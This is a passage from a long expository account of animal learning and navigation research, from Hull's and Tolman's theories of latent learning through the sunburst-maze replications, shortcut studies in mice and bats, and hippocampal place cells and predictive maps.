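| Same rat after one meal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.80 | 90% |
| New rat after one run and one meal | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.10 | 55% |

The second row leaves out the small amount that the meal adds to the habits. In a maze with 14 junctions, the experienced rat goes from about six wrong turns to one or two, while the new rat still makes about six. Tolman and Honzik had found roughly the same in their late-fed and always-fed rats.

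If the empty maze offers no incentive, K is zero, so the equation makes reaction potential zero too and the rat should not respond at all. Hull therefore still had to assume a hidden reward, although a very small one would be enough.

Croake credits the latent-learning experiments with pushing Hull to add K, but the textbook chapter emphasises Leo Crespi's work on changes in reward size. Crespi's rats became less vigorous as soon as he cut their reward from 64 pellets to 16. In Hull's theory habits never weaken, so a weaker habit couldn't explain the drop. Other rats, switched from 4 pellets to 16, improved more than the growth of a habit could explain. Hull thus had good reason to add K, which separates incentive from habit, even apart from latent learning.

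K doesn't solve the Y-maze problem, however. If the habits of turning left and right are equally strong, multiplying both by the same incentive leaves them equal. The theory needed an incentive that was larger on the left for a hungry rat and larger on the right for a thirsty one.

### Anticipatory goal responses

Hull already had a way to explain, using only stimuli and responses, how a goal could guide an animal before it got there. When a rat eats, it salivates, licks and chews, and it can make small parts of these movements with no food in its mouth. The sights and smells of the goal box come to trigger these partial movements, and so do similar or earlier cues along the way. Hull called such a movement a fractional anticipatory goal response. It is fractional because it is only part of eating, and anticipatory because it occurs before the rat reaches the food. The movement produces sensations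 of its own, which can become connected to a particular turn in the maze or add to the rat's motivation.

In the Y-maze, a sated rat would have to make faint eating movements near the food and faint drinking movements near the water. Cues from the left arm would then trigger the eating movements, and cues from the right arm the drinking movements. Hunger strengthens eating movements, so a hungry rat at the junction would feel more incentive to go left. If both habits are 0.5, drive is 10, and incentive (K) is 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the product is 5 for left and 1 for right. A thirsty rat would have the opposite incentives.

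This works, but it relies on movements that are hard to observe, in rats that had little reason to eat or drink during training. It also brings the theory close to Tolman's. The proposed response depends on where food is, becomes stronger when the rat needs food and helps it choose a path, so it does most of what an expectation does. The remaining difference is that Hull's version is a bodily response, so in principle someone could look for it.

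Spence took the idea further. By the 1950s he treated the anticipatory goal response as the source of incentive, and he held that in mazes a habit grows each time the response occurs, whether or not a reward follows. He also added incentive to drive instead of multiplying them:

E = H × (D + K)

In this version, a hungry rat can run through an empty maze even if K is zero, so the theory doesn't have to assume a hidden reward. Reward affects how the rat uses its habits, much as Tolman had said, but Spence still thought that most learning consists of connections between stimuli and responses. He could also imagine connections between one stimulus and another. In 1950 he argued that no scientific psychologist would take either the telephone switchboard or the map control room seriously as a theory of learning.

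In 1949, Tolman and Gleitman published a result that was even harder for stimulus–response theory to explain. Their rats went equally often to two distinctive end boxes and always found food in both. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and let the rats choose. Of the 25 rats, 22 avoided the side with the box where they had been shocked. If the rats had chosen at random, a result this lopsided would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

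The rats had never received a shock in the maze itself, and they had no reason to prefer one turn over the other. A stimulus–response theorist can still explain their choice, but the explanation needs more steps. Each box must have its own anticipatory response, the cues at the junction must trigger it, and the sensations it produces must have become connected to fear during the shock. It is simpler to suppose that the rats knew which box was on which side. Even so, they needed to know only what lay at the end of each arm, and nothing about other routes to it.

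### Guthrie's theory without reinforcement

Edwin Guthrie never thought that learning required reinforcement. In his 1937 reply to Tolman, *Tolman on Associative Learning*, he discussed rats that learn to pull a pan of food towards them by a string. The experimenter first draws the pan away while the rat is eating, or jiggles the string, so that the rat grabs and pulls. Because it has pulled while hungry and in sight of the string, it will later pull without prompting. Food matters mainly because it ends the hunger. A rat that has eaten its fill has no chance to learn another response to being hungry near a string, so it will still pull weeks later.

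A nibble of food, by contrast, starts the rat salivating and chewing, and some of this activity may last until the next trial. Guthrie called it a set to eat, and it is very close to Hull's anticipatory goal response. Guthrie was even willing to let Tolman call it an expectation, as long as the word didn't imply that rats have language.

Such a set might make Blodgett's rats more purposeful once they found food, which could help Guthrie explain why they improved. To explain why hungry and thirsty rats go to different sides, he would need separate sets for food and water, as Hull did.

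Guthrie also complained, reasonably, that Tolman's kinds of learning seemed to apply only to "very nice and very wise people", whereas association explained his own wrong acts rather well. The hungry rats that kept running to water made the sort of mistake he had in mind. A theory that rats have maps must also explain why they so often fail to use them.

### Why stimulus–response theory lost its dominance

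The latent-learning experiments most weakened the claim that habits grow only as rewards accumulate. When John Seward tried in 1947 to derive latent learning from Hull's theory, he kept much of Hull's vocabulary but had to give up the postulate that successive reinforcements add up. Postman reports that Seward assumed instead that a stimulus and a response become connected in one trial, without reinforcement. Spence later abandoned the same claim for learning in mazes.

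Hull kept reinforcement in his theory but counted many more events as reinforcing. If leaving an empty maze or escaping from a blind alley counts, it is difficult to design an experiment without reinforcement. The theory was still open to some objections. Postman cites Leeper's argument that satisfying a rat's curiosity can't be the hidden reward, since this would strengthen wandering around the maze rather than running to the goal with few errors.

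The later stimulus–response theories fitted the results better than Hull's 1943 version, and some of the changes had independent support. But each change also gave theorists more freedom to explain results after the fact. By assuming an unseen movement of the rat's mouth and choosing how strongly each cue triggered it, they could explain almost any choice the rat made. The experiments refuted Hull's early theory, but stimulus–response theorists kept the general approach by making it more like Tolman's and harder to test.

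Stimulus–response theory had problems besides latent learning. Sheffield and Roby showed that rats will learn a response for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value and so can't reduce a need for food. Hull replied that reinforcement consists in reducing the sensations that go with a drive, such as those of an empty stomach. Humphreys found that reinforcing a response on half the trials can establish it as well as reinforcing it every time, and can make it last longer once reinforcement stops. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each reinforcement strengthens a habit and the habit's strength determines how long the response lasts.

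The search for general laws also ran into trouble. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that Hull and Spence hoped to understand simple connections in simple experiments and later use them to explain the full complexity of behaviour. Garcia (1981) describes work in which hungry rats received food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats learned to avoid a size but not a taste when a shock followed, and a taste but not a size when illness followed. Garcia also found that the illness didn't have to follow immediately, whereas Hull's followers had put the limit for a single reinforcement at about 30 seconds. Learning evidently depends on which stimulus goes with which outcome, and a law that treats them all alike will miss this.

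Delmore (2024) notes in *Re-charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps nonetheless has a reputation as an early demonstration that behaviourism failed to fit the facts. Textbooks have helped to spread this story. Robert Jensen reviewed 48 of them, published from 1948 to 2004, and found, among other persistent errors, the claim that behavioural theories could not account for latent learning. He is right that they could, although Hull's theory had to change a good deal first.

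Another error concerns B. F. Skinner, probably the best-known behaviourist of the later twentieth century. Jensen objects that textbooks present Skinner as a stimulus–response theorist who thought learning required reinforcement, and then treat latent learning as a refutation of him. Skinner did study how the consequences of an action affect how often an animal repeats it, which is a different project from explaining all learning by reinforced connections. Guthrie's theory did not need reinforcement either, and Tolman was himself a behaviourist. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, likewise complains that textbooks leave out most varieties of behaviourism, along with attempts to reconcile its theories, such as MacCorquodale and Meehl's, which found many points of agreement between Hull and Tolman.

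Psychologists still use stimulus–response connections to explain habits. Dolan and Dayan discuss habits alongside choices that depend on what the animal currently wants, and a rat may well be capable of both. Spence and Lippitt's sated rats chose according to their needs, but their thirsty rats learned the way to the water and kept going there after they became hungry.

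## The sunburst maze and the search for shortcuts

None of the experiments described so far required a rat to take a route it had never run, so a strip map would have been enough for all of them. Tolman admitted in 1948 that latent learning does not show how wide a rat's map is.

An experimenter can test whether a rat has a comprehensive map by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the rat still heads for the food. Detour tests on neural networks rely on the same reasoning. Tolman cited an accident that Karl Lashley reported in 1929, in which a couple of rats that had learned a maze pushed back its cover, climbed out and ran straight across the top to the food.

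Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, set out to produce such shortcuts. They conceded that Tolman's theory had become hard to distinguish from its rivals. If "the rat expects food" means only that a hungry rat will run down the path it trained on, then an expectation is only a response tendency. They therefore adopted a stricter definition. A rat expects food at a place if it takes the path that points directly there when its usual path is blocked and others are open.

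### Eighteen new paths

The experiment used 56 female rats, about three months old, which had recently spent 18 days running a different maze. In the new maze, a rat crossed a round table three feet wide, entered a walled alley on the far side and then followed narrow raised paths, turning left, right and right again, to reach a food box. The last stretch was five feet long. The only light in the room came from a 5-watt desk lamp that stood six inches behind the food box and shone back along this stretch. Each rat had 12 training trials over four days, and the last five covered the whole route.

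On the fifth day the experimenters blocked the alley and took away the rest of the route, including the food box. They placed 18 new paths around the table, ten degrees apart, like the rays of the sun. Path 1 pointed directly to the right, and path 6 to where the food had been. Each rat had six minutes to run to the end of a path.

Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6 and nine (17 per cent) took path 1, the next most popular. Three other rats never chose. The experimenters counted only 12 of the paths, so an even spread would have put four or five rats on each. Only five rats took either of the two paths closest to the old route.

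Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned to head for the food's location, not just to make a sequence of turns. They thought that the 64 per cent that went elsewhere needed a few more days of training. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan tested this in 1947 with up to nine periods of training, and their rats still showed no significant tendency to head for the food. By 1948 Tolman was listing too much repetition of the original path as one cause of narrow maps. Both ideas could be true, but together they allowed him to blame a failure on either too little training or too much.

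### The short paths, the slow choices and the lamp

The room was too small for six full-length paths on the left, so the experimenters made these two feet long instead of six and left them out of the results. Eight rats ran down one of these short paths first, and the experimenters recorded their next choice. Four of the eight then chose path 1, and without them that path was hardly more popular than chance would predict. But leaving out the short paths can't explain why path 6 was so popular. Even if the other four rats all chose it next, 15 others chose it first, and an even spread over 18 paths would have put only about three rats on each.

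The rats took three and a half minutes on average to make a choice, which counted only when they reached the end of a path. Every rat went round the edge of the table and tried more than one path before choosing one. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, find such hesitation hard to reconcile with a well-formed map. But a rat might hesitate in any maze that had changed overnight, whatever it knew. More importantly, the delay gave the rats time to compare how the lamp looked from different paths.

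The lamp was almost exactly where the food had been, so a rat could have found the right path by running towards the light. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the rats had faced the lamp head-on during training, but saw it at an angle of 50 degrees from path 6. If that was similar enough to attract them, paths 5 and 7, at 40 and 60 degrees, should have attracted them too, but only five rats took either. Tolman and colleagues agreed that the rats needed the lamp, but thought they used it as a landmark to judge where they were.

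Duvelle and Grieves reply that nobody knows how bright or direct the lamp looked from each path. The experimenters could have settled this by keeping the lamp away from the food or by moving it before the test, but they did neither.

### Forty-seven experiments

Duvelle and Grieves gathered 13 published studies that used this kind of maze, including the original. These contain 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. For each experiment, they identified the kind of path that the subjects chose most, provided the subjects chose it more often than chance would predict.

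| Most popular choice | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| A path next to the old route | 32% |
| No clear preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with nothing remarkable about it | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| A path towards a light | 6% |

Seventeen per cent of the 47 experiments is eight, including the original. Duvelle and Grieves counted ties as shortcuts, so the figure is, if anything, too high. None of the six studies published in the 20 years after the original found the effect. It first reappeared in 1967, in a group of four blind rats. In 1979 Harley's rats also preferred the shortcut, by 12 to 5, but in her maze the shortcut was right next to the old route. In her second experiment only 15 of 34 rats took the shortcut, and most of the others took the path on the other side of the old route.

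This count gives four blind rats the same weight as Tolman's 53, and a small group can easily fail to show a preference that a larger one would reveal. Many of the experimenters also changed the maze on purpose, for example by enclosing it or moving the start. The two closest copies are therefore more informative. Gentry and colleagues in 1947 and Birch and Korn in 1958 rebuilt the apparatus and followed the original training schedule, and neither team found that rats preferred the shortcut. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, more than half the rats made no final choice.

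Nobody knows why the first result was so different. Tolman's rats came from two strains, one bred for good maze learning and one for poor, but both took the shortcut about equally often. Duvelle and Grieves suggest that the home cages may have influenced the rats. A year later, Ritchie, who worked in Tolman's laboratory, found that rats in another maze were steering by their home cages, which were in the same room. If the cages were beyond the food in the sunburst experiment, their smell or sound could have drawn the rats that way. This is a guess, because Tolman and colleagues did not report where the cages were.

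Ritchie also tried a version of the sunburst in which he moved the start to the opposite side of the table before the test. Of the 42 rats that chose a path, 24 took the outermost one on the side of the room where the food had been. Tolman took this as a sign that the rats had a fairly wide map, which was accurate about the side of the room if not the exact spot. But an illuminated wall probably guided these rats, since Ritchie found no preference for any path when he left the wall out.

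The rats most often chose a path next to the old one, but they did not favour the neighbouring path that would have met the old route farther on, as they might have if they were trying to get round the block. They also took neighbouring paths that led away from the food, and when experimenters closed these, they preferred the next ones along. Duvelle and Grieves think many rats were repeating what they had learned to do at the table, running roughly straight ahead. Untrained rats showed some of the same tendency, so the layout of the maze probably contributes as well.

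The lamp seems to have mattered less to rats than critics supposed. When Gentry's team and Birch and Korn moved the lamp, the rats didn't follow it. In a circular maze that Gentry, Brown and Lee used in 1948, one path led straight to both the lamp and the place where the food had been, but most rats took paths next to the old route, which led the other way. These results make it less likely that Tolman's rats were just running to the light, though they can't rule it out for his room and lamp.

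Tolman's 1948 article, which made the experiment famous, has more than 4,000 citations. Half of the 12 replications have fewer than ten.

### People in the same maze

The lamp had more influence on people in virtual versions of the maze. In 2023, Doner and colleagues moved the lamp before the test, and many participants headed for its new position, even when this took them away from the goal.

Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, found a more complicated pattern. They had 60 people wearing virtual-reality headsets learn a route to a packet of crisps. Twenty had a lamp above the goal in both training and test, and they tended to choose paths in the general direction of the goal, though only four took path 6 itself. Another 20 never had a lamp and tended to choose paths next to the old route. For the last 20, the lamp moved to the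 opposite side before the test. Some followed it, but the group's typical choice was also next to the old route.

Wilson and Wilson conclude that the lamp served mainly as a beacon, a landmark at the goal that people can walk towards. But if the lamp had been only a beacon, the last group should mostly have followed it. The results also fit Tolman's suggestion that a lamp can help an animal work out its own location.

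Afterwards, Wilson and Wilson put everyone back in the original maze and asked them to point to the crisps. The three groups were about equally accurate, with average errors of 26 to 33 degrees. Most people could also draw a fairly accurate plan of the maze, but those who drew better plans were no better at choosing a path. People can evidently know roughly where a goal is and still not take the path towards it.

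The same may be true of rats. In the test, the food box is visibly gone and the maze looks new, so a rat may be too anxious or too curious to use what it knows. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a rat has no map. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the sunburst maze alone is a poor demonstration of map use. They don't reject cognitive maps, though, and see other evidence for them in behaviour and in the brain.

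### Three simpler explanations of a shortcut

Even if other laboratories had repeated Tolman's result, it would not have proved that rats have maps. In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett described three simpler ways an animal might appear to take a new shortcut.

One is that the animal has taken the route before. An experimenter can usually prevent this in a laboratory, but researchers rarely know everywhere a wild animal has been.

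Another explanation is that the animal recognises familiar landmarks from a new angle. Suppose it knows places A and B but has never travelled between them. From A it may see a tree that stands near B, walk towards the tree and then find B in its usual way. It doesn't need to know where B is relative to A. This seems to explain James Gould's 1986 report that honeybees flew directly between two feeding sites. Other researchers either couldn't repeat the result or could do so only when the bees could see prominent landmarks near the other site. Bennett thought the same explanation might apply to Emil Menzel's chimpanzees. Menzel carried them around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food, and they later collected it by shorter routes.

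The last is path integration, in which an animal keeps a running total of its own movements and so knows the direction and distance of a place without using landmarks. The sunburst rats could have chosen path 6 this way. From the centre of the table, the training route went roughly 3 feet forward, 1.5 feet left, 1.5 feet forward and 5 feet right. That adds up to 4.5 feet forward and 3.5 feet right, a direction about 52 degrees from path 1, and path 6 was at 50 degrees. Path integration would also explain how four blind rats managed the task. Duvelle and Grieves object that such totals are imprecise, so Tolman's rats should often have strayed onto paths 5 and 7, which they rarely took. The map theory doesn't easily explain this sharp preference either, unless the rats' maps were remarkably precise.

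A convincing test must therefore use an animal whose past movements are known, remove any landmark it could approach, and prevent it from relying on its own movements. Carrying the animal to an unfamiliar starting point helps with the last requirement. Bennett found no experiment on any species, including humans, that excluded all three explanations, and he recommended abandoning the term "cognitive map". He also complained that researchers used the term to mean different things. Charles Gallistel, for example, counted any representation of space as a cognitive map, so by his definition every animal had one.

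Bennett's standard is demanding, but the basic objection is sound. A shortcut is evidence of a cognitive map only if the animal had to work it out from what it knew about the places at either end. The review *Navigating space and the developing mind* still treats equating shortcuts with cognitive maps as a misconception.

### Mice and bats

The evidence from rats has not improved much since then. In 2013 Grieves and Dudchenko found that rats failed to take a new shortcut but could take one they had experienced before. Mice have done somewhat better. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024) hid food in one of 100 holes in a round arena 120 centimetres across. The mice always entered by the same door and learned to run to one food site, A, and later to another, B. When both sites were empty, five of eight mice went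 to B and then on to A.

A memorised sequence of movements would not have been enough. Krishnan and Cowan (2024) point out in *Building a cognitive map through self-motion* that a mouse that knew only how to run from the door to each site would have had to go back to the door first. Landmarks don't explain the shortcut either. Xu and colleagues trained eight more mice and then let them in from the opposite side. These mice ran to where B would have been if the arena had turned with the door, and then to the corresponding place for A.

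However, the route was clearly new for only two of the five mice. While learning B, the other three had sometimes checked A and then run directly to B, so they had already covered the same ground in the opposite direction.

Xu and colleagues explain the shortcut by path integration, so it doesn't meet Bennett's standard. But it involves more than keeping track of the way home. Suppose that, seen from the door, A is 70 centimetres forward and 30 to the left, and B is 50 centimetres forward and 40 to the right. To get from B to A, the mouse must go 20 centimetres farther forward and 70 to the left. It can work this out only by combining its memories of two separate journeys. The result relates two places other than the door, which is enough to count as a cognitive map, though a very small one.

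The mice's maps were also limited. Mice that entered by a different door on each trial never learned where the food was, even though pictures on the walls could have helped them. Those that trained from one door went to the wrong place when they started from another. Tolman expected a comprehensive map to be useful even after the starting point changed, but these mice's maps were not.

Bats provide the best evidence for wider maps. For *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world* (2020), Harten and colleagues fitted 22 young Egyptian fruit bats with GPS devices before the bats first left their roost. They recorded every foraging flight for several months, so they could tell which routes were new. The bats often flew straight between two parts of their range that they had never flown between before.

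Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, considers path integration an unlikely explanation because many of these flights neither began nor ended at the roost. When the researchers released bats in places the bats had never been, they often flew straight home. Harten and colleagues used a drone to film what the bats could have seen along the way, but Miller thinks the bats may still have steered by landmarks visible from far away.

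A larger study, *Cognitive map-based navigation in wild bats* (2020), supports the same view. The researchers tracked 172 fruit bats over four years and found frequent shortcuts among long, straight flights to particular trees. They used simulations and other analyses to rule out simpler strategies. But they had no record of each bat from its first flight onward, so they could be less sure than Harten's team that a given route was new.

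Distant landmarks are less likely to explain the results in *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, by Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues. They moved bats to another location and found that the bats could work out where they were and navigate for several kilometres by echolocation alone. Echoes reveal only what is fairly close, so a bat can't use them to detect a landmark near home from kilometres away. The bats could still have moved from one familiar landmark to the next, perhaps along a route they already knew. None of these studies rules out everything on Bennett's list, but together they make a map the most plausible explanation, at least for bats.

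An animal may also have a wide map of one area and a narrow map of another. Miller cites evidence that chimpanzees and elephants keep to fixed routes near the edges of their ranges and navigate more flexibly in the central areas, where they spend most of their time.

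## Place learning and the map in the rat's brain

A cross-shaped maze allows a simpler test than the sunburst. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and finds food in the west arm. It may have learned where the food is, or it may just have learned to turn left at the junction. To find out which, an experimenter starts it in the north arm. The rat will turn right into the west arm if it learned the place, or left into the east arm if it learned the turn.

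Rats can learn some mazes without sight. Early in the twentieth century, John Watson ran blinded rats through a maze with one start and one goal, and they did about as well as rats that could see (Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij, 2024, *Rodent maze studies*). Rats without a sense of smell also learned the maze. The rats probably relied on the feel of their own movements.

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a cross-shaped maze to compare two tasks. Their rats started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite one. For some rats the food stayed in the same arm, so they had to learn a place. For others the experimenters moved the food whenever they changed the start, so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the place much faster than the turn, and the experimenters called heading for the goal "simpler and more primitive". But the comparison favoured place learning,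 because a rat that simply went back to where it had last eaten would do well if the food stayed put and badly if it moved.

Hugh Blodgett, who had published the first latent-learning experiment, reached the opposite conclusion with McCutchan in 1947. Their rats always ran from the same start to the same goal, in plain surroundings with a single landmark, a reflective disc ten inches across. When Blodgett and McCutchan moved the disc to the other side of the room, most of the rats kept making the same turn. *Place vs. Response Learning* points out that this test had its own flaw. A rat that followed the disc might have learned only to approach a stimulus, without knowing the place. Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects and changed the starting arm instead of moving a landmark.

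### Why rats do both

Over the next decade, some laboratories found that rats preferred places and others that they preferred turns. Much of the disagreement was due to differences in the room and the amount of training. Rats tend to learn places when there is plenty to see around the maze, and turns when there is little. With a fixed start and goal, most rats go to the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot. In water mazes the order is often reversed, perhaps because swimming is stressful. Stress and longer gaps between trials also favour turns.

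Tolman had anticipated some of this in 1948, when he listed too much repetition of one path, brain damage, too few cues, and overly strong motivation or frustration as causes of narrow strip maps. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle wrote that a rat "will use all relevant cues" and that further attempts to prove that rats are by nature one kind of learner would be fruitless. *Place versus response learning revisited* reports that well-trained rats in a maze with several radiating arms showed strong knowledge of both the place and the turn when the experimenters tested each separately.

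Place learning and turn learning also have different effects when the food loses its value. If experimenters pair the food with an injection that makes the rats ill, rats that have learned a place tend to stop going there, while rats that have learned a turn are more likely to keep making it. The place learners therefore resemble Spence and Lippitt's sated rats, which went to food or water according to what they needed.

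Still, calling a rat a place learner only describes where it went. The rat doesn't need a comprehensive map to reach the west arm from a new start, because it may recognise a window near the food and head for it. Andrew Bennett raised this objection about familiar landmarks, and a probe from the opposite arm can't fully answer it.

### Inactivating the hippocampus and the caudate nucleus

Neuroscientists returned to the cross maze to test whether different parts of the brain support the two kinds of learning. Packard and McGaugh (1996) reported the best-known experiment in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*. They trained rats four times a day, always from the same start to the same food arm, in a room with visible landmarks. On days 8 and 16, they gave each rat a single trial from the arm opposite its usual start.

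Three minutes before each of these trials, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences nerve cells. They injected it on both sides of the brain, into either the hippocampus or the outer part of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps control movement.

| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
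| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

Packard and McGaugh found what neuroscientists call a double dissociation. Lidocaine in the hippocampus disrupted the rats' choice of place on day 8 but left them able to repeat the turn on day 16, while lidocaine in the caudate nucleus on day 16 stopped them from repeating the turn but left them able to find the place. The day 8 hippocampus result alone would have been hard to interpret, because lidocaine might have confused the rats, or choosing a place might simply be harder than repeating a turn and so easier to disrupt. But general confusion should have disrupted both choices wherever the drug was injected, and if choosing a place were just harder, no injection should have abolished the turn and spared the place. The dissociation is especially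 persuasive because both choices involve the same maze, hunger and running.

The bottom right cell of the table is the most interesting for the theory of latent learning. By day 16, untreated rats no longer went to the place, but rats with the caudate nucleus silenced went straight to it. The rats therefore still knew where the food was, even though untreated rats no longer acted on that knowledge.

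On day 8, rats with a silenced hippocampus did not fall back on the turn, which suggests that the habit was not yet strong enough to guide them. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard describes a 1999 follow-up in which he tried to speed up or delay the change. After early training sessions, he injected glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another. Rats that received it in the hippocampus still went to the place on day 16, while rats that received it in the caudate nucleus were already repeating the turn on day 8.

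Studies of permanent damage mostly agree. Damage to the hippocampus impairs the learning of places but not of turns, and sometimes helps rats learn a turn. The division between one structure for maps and another for habits isn't neat, though, because damage to the inner part of the same region of the forebrain makes rats rely less on places and more on turns. None of these experiments shows what the hippocampus contains, and rats may need it to find a place even if it holds nothing organised like a map.

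### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from single cells in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Some cells fired mainly when the rat was in a particular part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists now call these place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. Different cells have different fields, so the pattern of firing across many cells depends on where the animal is. In another environment, the same cells usually have a new arrangement of fields.

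O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built a theory on this in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They argued that the hippocampus represents places in a framework fixed to the world, regardless of which way the animal is facing, and that other parts of the brain support the learning of routes and responses. This was close to Tolman's distinction between comprehensive maps and habits, but O'Keefe and Nadel also tied the map to a specific part of the brain.

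*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that critics had accused Tolman's followers of arguing in a circle. Tolman's followers inferred a map from an animal's flexible behaviour, but could describe the map only as whatever made the behaviour flexible. The discovery of place cells helped with this complaint by giving them something they could measure separately from the behaviour.

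A place cell by itself is more like a "you are here" marker than a map, because it doesn't indicate how far away anything else is. Grid cells, which researchers discovered in 2005 in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, seemed to supply some of that missing information. Each one fires at many points, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. This pattern could serve as a measure of distance, somewhat like the grid on a printed map, but it isn't perfectly rigid. Yasinski's *Memories Can Distort the Brain's GPS* describes two studies of rats in which rewards influenced the grid cells.

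### Decoding position from firing

If place cells carry information about position, a researcher should be able to work out where a rat is without looking at it. The usual method starts by recording the cells while a camera tracks the animal, which gives each cell's average number of spikes in each place. For a new moment, the researcher calculates how probable each place is, given the spikes:

P(x | n₁, n₂, …) ∝ P(x) · Π [ λᵢ(x)^nᵢ · e^(−λᵢ(x)) ], multiplied over all cells i

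Here x is a place, nᵢ is the number of spikes that cell i fired in a short window, and λᵢ(x) is the average number it fires at x in a window of that length. P(x) is the probability, before considering the spikes, that the animal was at x. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and vary randomly around their averages, which is only roughly true.

Suppose a rat is equally likely, before any spikes are counted, to be at the left end, middle or right end of a track. In each window, cell A averages 2 spikes at the left end, 1 in the middle and 0.25 at the right end, and cell B has the reverse pattern. If A fires twice and B stays silent, the formula gives the left end a probability of 75 per cent, the middle 24 per cent and the right end 1 per cent. With dozens of cells, the estimates can be much sharper. The researcher checks them against recordings left out of the first step,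 as with a probe on a language model.

As with a probe, successful decoding doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses the information. It also doesn't show that the cells relate the places to one another, because the researcher supplied the floor plan. The decoder would work just as well if each cell were an arbitrary label for one spot, unconnected to the labels of nearby spots. Position also correlates with other things, such as speed and the expectation of food, and a cell may be responding to one of those.

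### Stimulating place cells

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) observe in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* that for decades the evidence on place cells was mainly correlational. They set out to test whether changing the cells' activity would change behaviour. Their mice ran along a two-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait in an unmarked reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed the trial if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the far wall. The mice succeeded on about 61 per cent of trials.

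The mice had genetically altered cells that lit up when active and fired in response to light. In each session the researchers recorded about 600 cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus, and found about 140 with place fields on the track. They then chose one group of cells and stimulated it for a second whenever the mouse crossed the middle of the track.

When the researchers stimulated cells with fields in the reward zone, the mice licked more in the middle of the track, as if they had already arrived. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded, and licking increased more when more of them did. Stimulating cells with fields near the start did not have this effect on licking, but it made the mice run past the reward zone more often. As a control, the researchers activated a larger number of cells without place fields. Neither change occurred, so general excitement in the hippocampus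 can't explain the results.

The extra licking could also mean that the cells signalled "reward" and not "this part of the track", since licking before the sugar water arrives is much like Hull's anticipatory goal response. Two studies make this plausible. Qian, Li and Magee (2025) found in *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* that in a familiar setting about half of a mouse's place cells were tied to fixed locations and about half to the goal. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) report in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* that when they moved a hidden reward, some cells' fields shifted to keep the same position relative to it.

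The cells with fields near the start are better evidence for a signal about place, because there was no reward there. A mouse that thought it was farther back than it was would probably overshoot the reward zone. The result doesn't entirely fit this explanation, though, because the same stimulation also led some mice to stop in the reward zone without licking in time. A straight track also can't show whether a mouse would use such signals to plan a new route.

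*A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* describes stimulating the pathway from the hippocampus to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Four mice moved their mouths more and slowed down, while three control mice didn't. The stimulation didn't select cells by the places they respond to, so the experiment provides little evidence about maps, but it identifies one route by which hippocampal activity could affect what an animal does.

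### Places or predictions

Some theorists doubt that place cells represent geometry and think they represent the states an animal can expect to reach, as in Dayan's successor representation. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* uses the example of a living room. A brain that only records which positions tend to follow each other will learn that a spot one step away often comes next and a spot four steps away rarely does. It learns the room's layout without encoding anything inherently spatial. A cell that represents expected visits to the sofa would fire most at the sofa and less with each step away, so its activity would look like an ordinary place field.

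The theories make different predictions when an animal has regular habits. Suppose it always runs along a track from left to right, the discount is 0.9, and a cell represents expected visits to place 10, counting the present one. The cell's value is 1 at place 10, 0.9 at place 9 and 0.81 at place 8, but 0 at place 11, because the animal never goes back. The field therefore stretches backwards, against the direction of travel. The predictive theory thus explains why place fields on tracks shift in this direction.

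In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Lauren Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on recordings from animals moving freely in square boxes. They compared CA1 with the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. Their model learned expected visits from the paths of real rodents, which reflected the animals' habits of running along walls and lingering in corners. They compared it with a model trained on random paths and with simulated place cells that made no predictions. They scored each by how well the similarities between its activity in different parts of the box matched those in the recordings.

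| Recordings | Predictions from real paths | Predictions from random paths | Simulated place cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subiculum | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CA1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

In the subiculum, predictions from real paths fitted significantly better than either alternative. The model also accounted for cells that fire in several corners of a box, since a rat in one corner will probably soon run along the wall to the next. In CA1, where researchers have done much of the work on place cells, the model had no significant advantage. The CA1 recordings came from only eight rats, so the analysis could have missed a small advantage.

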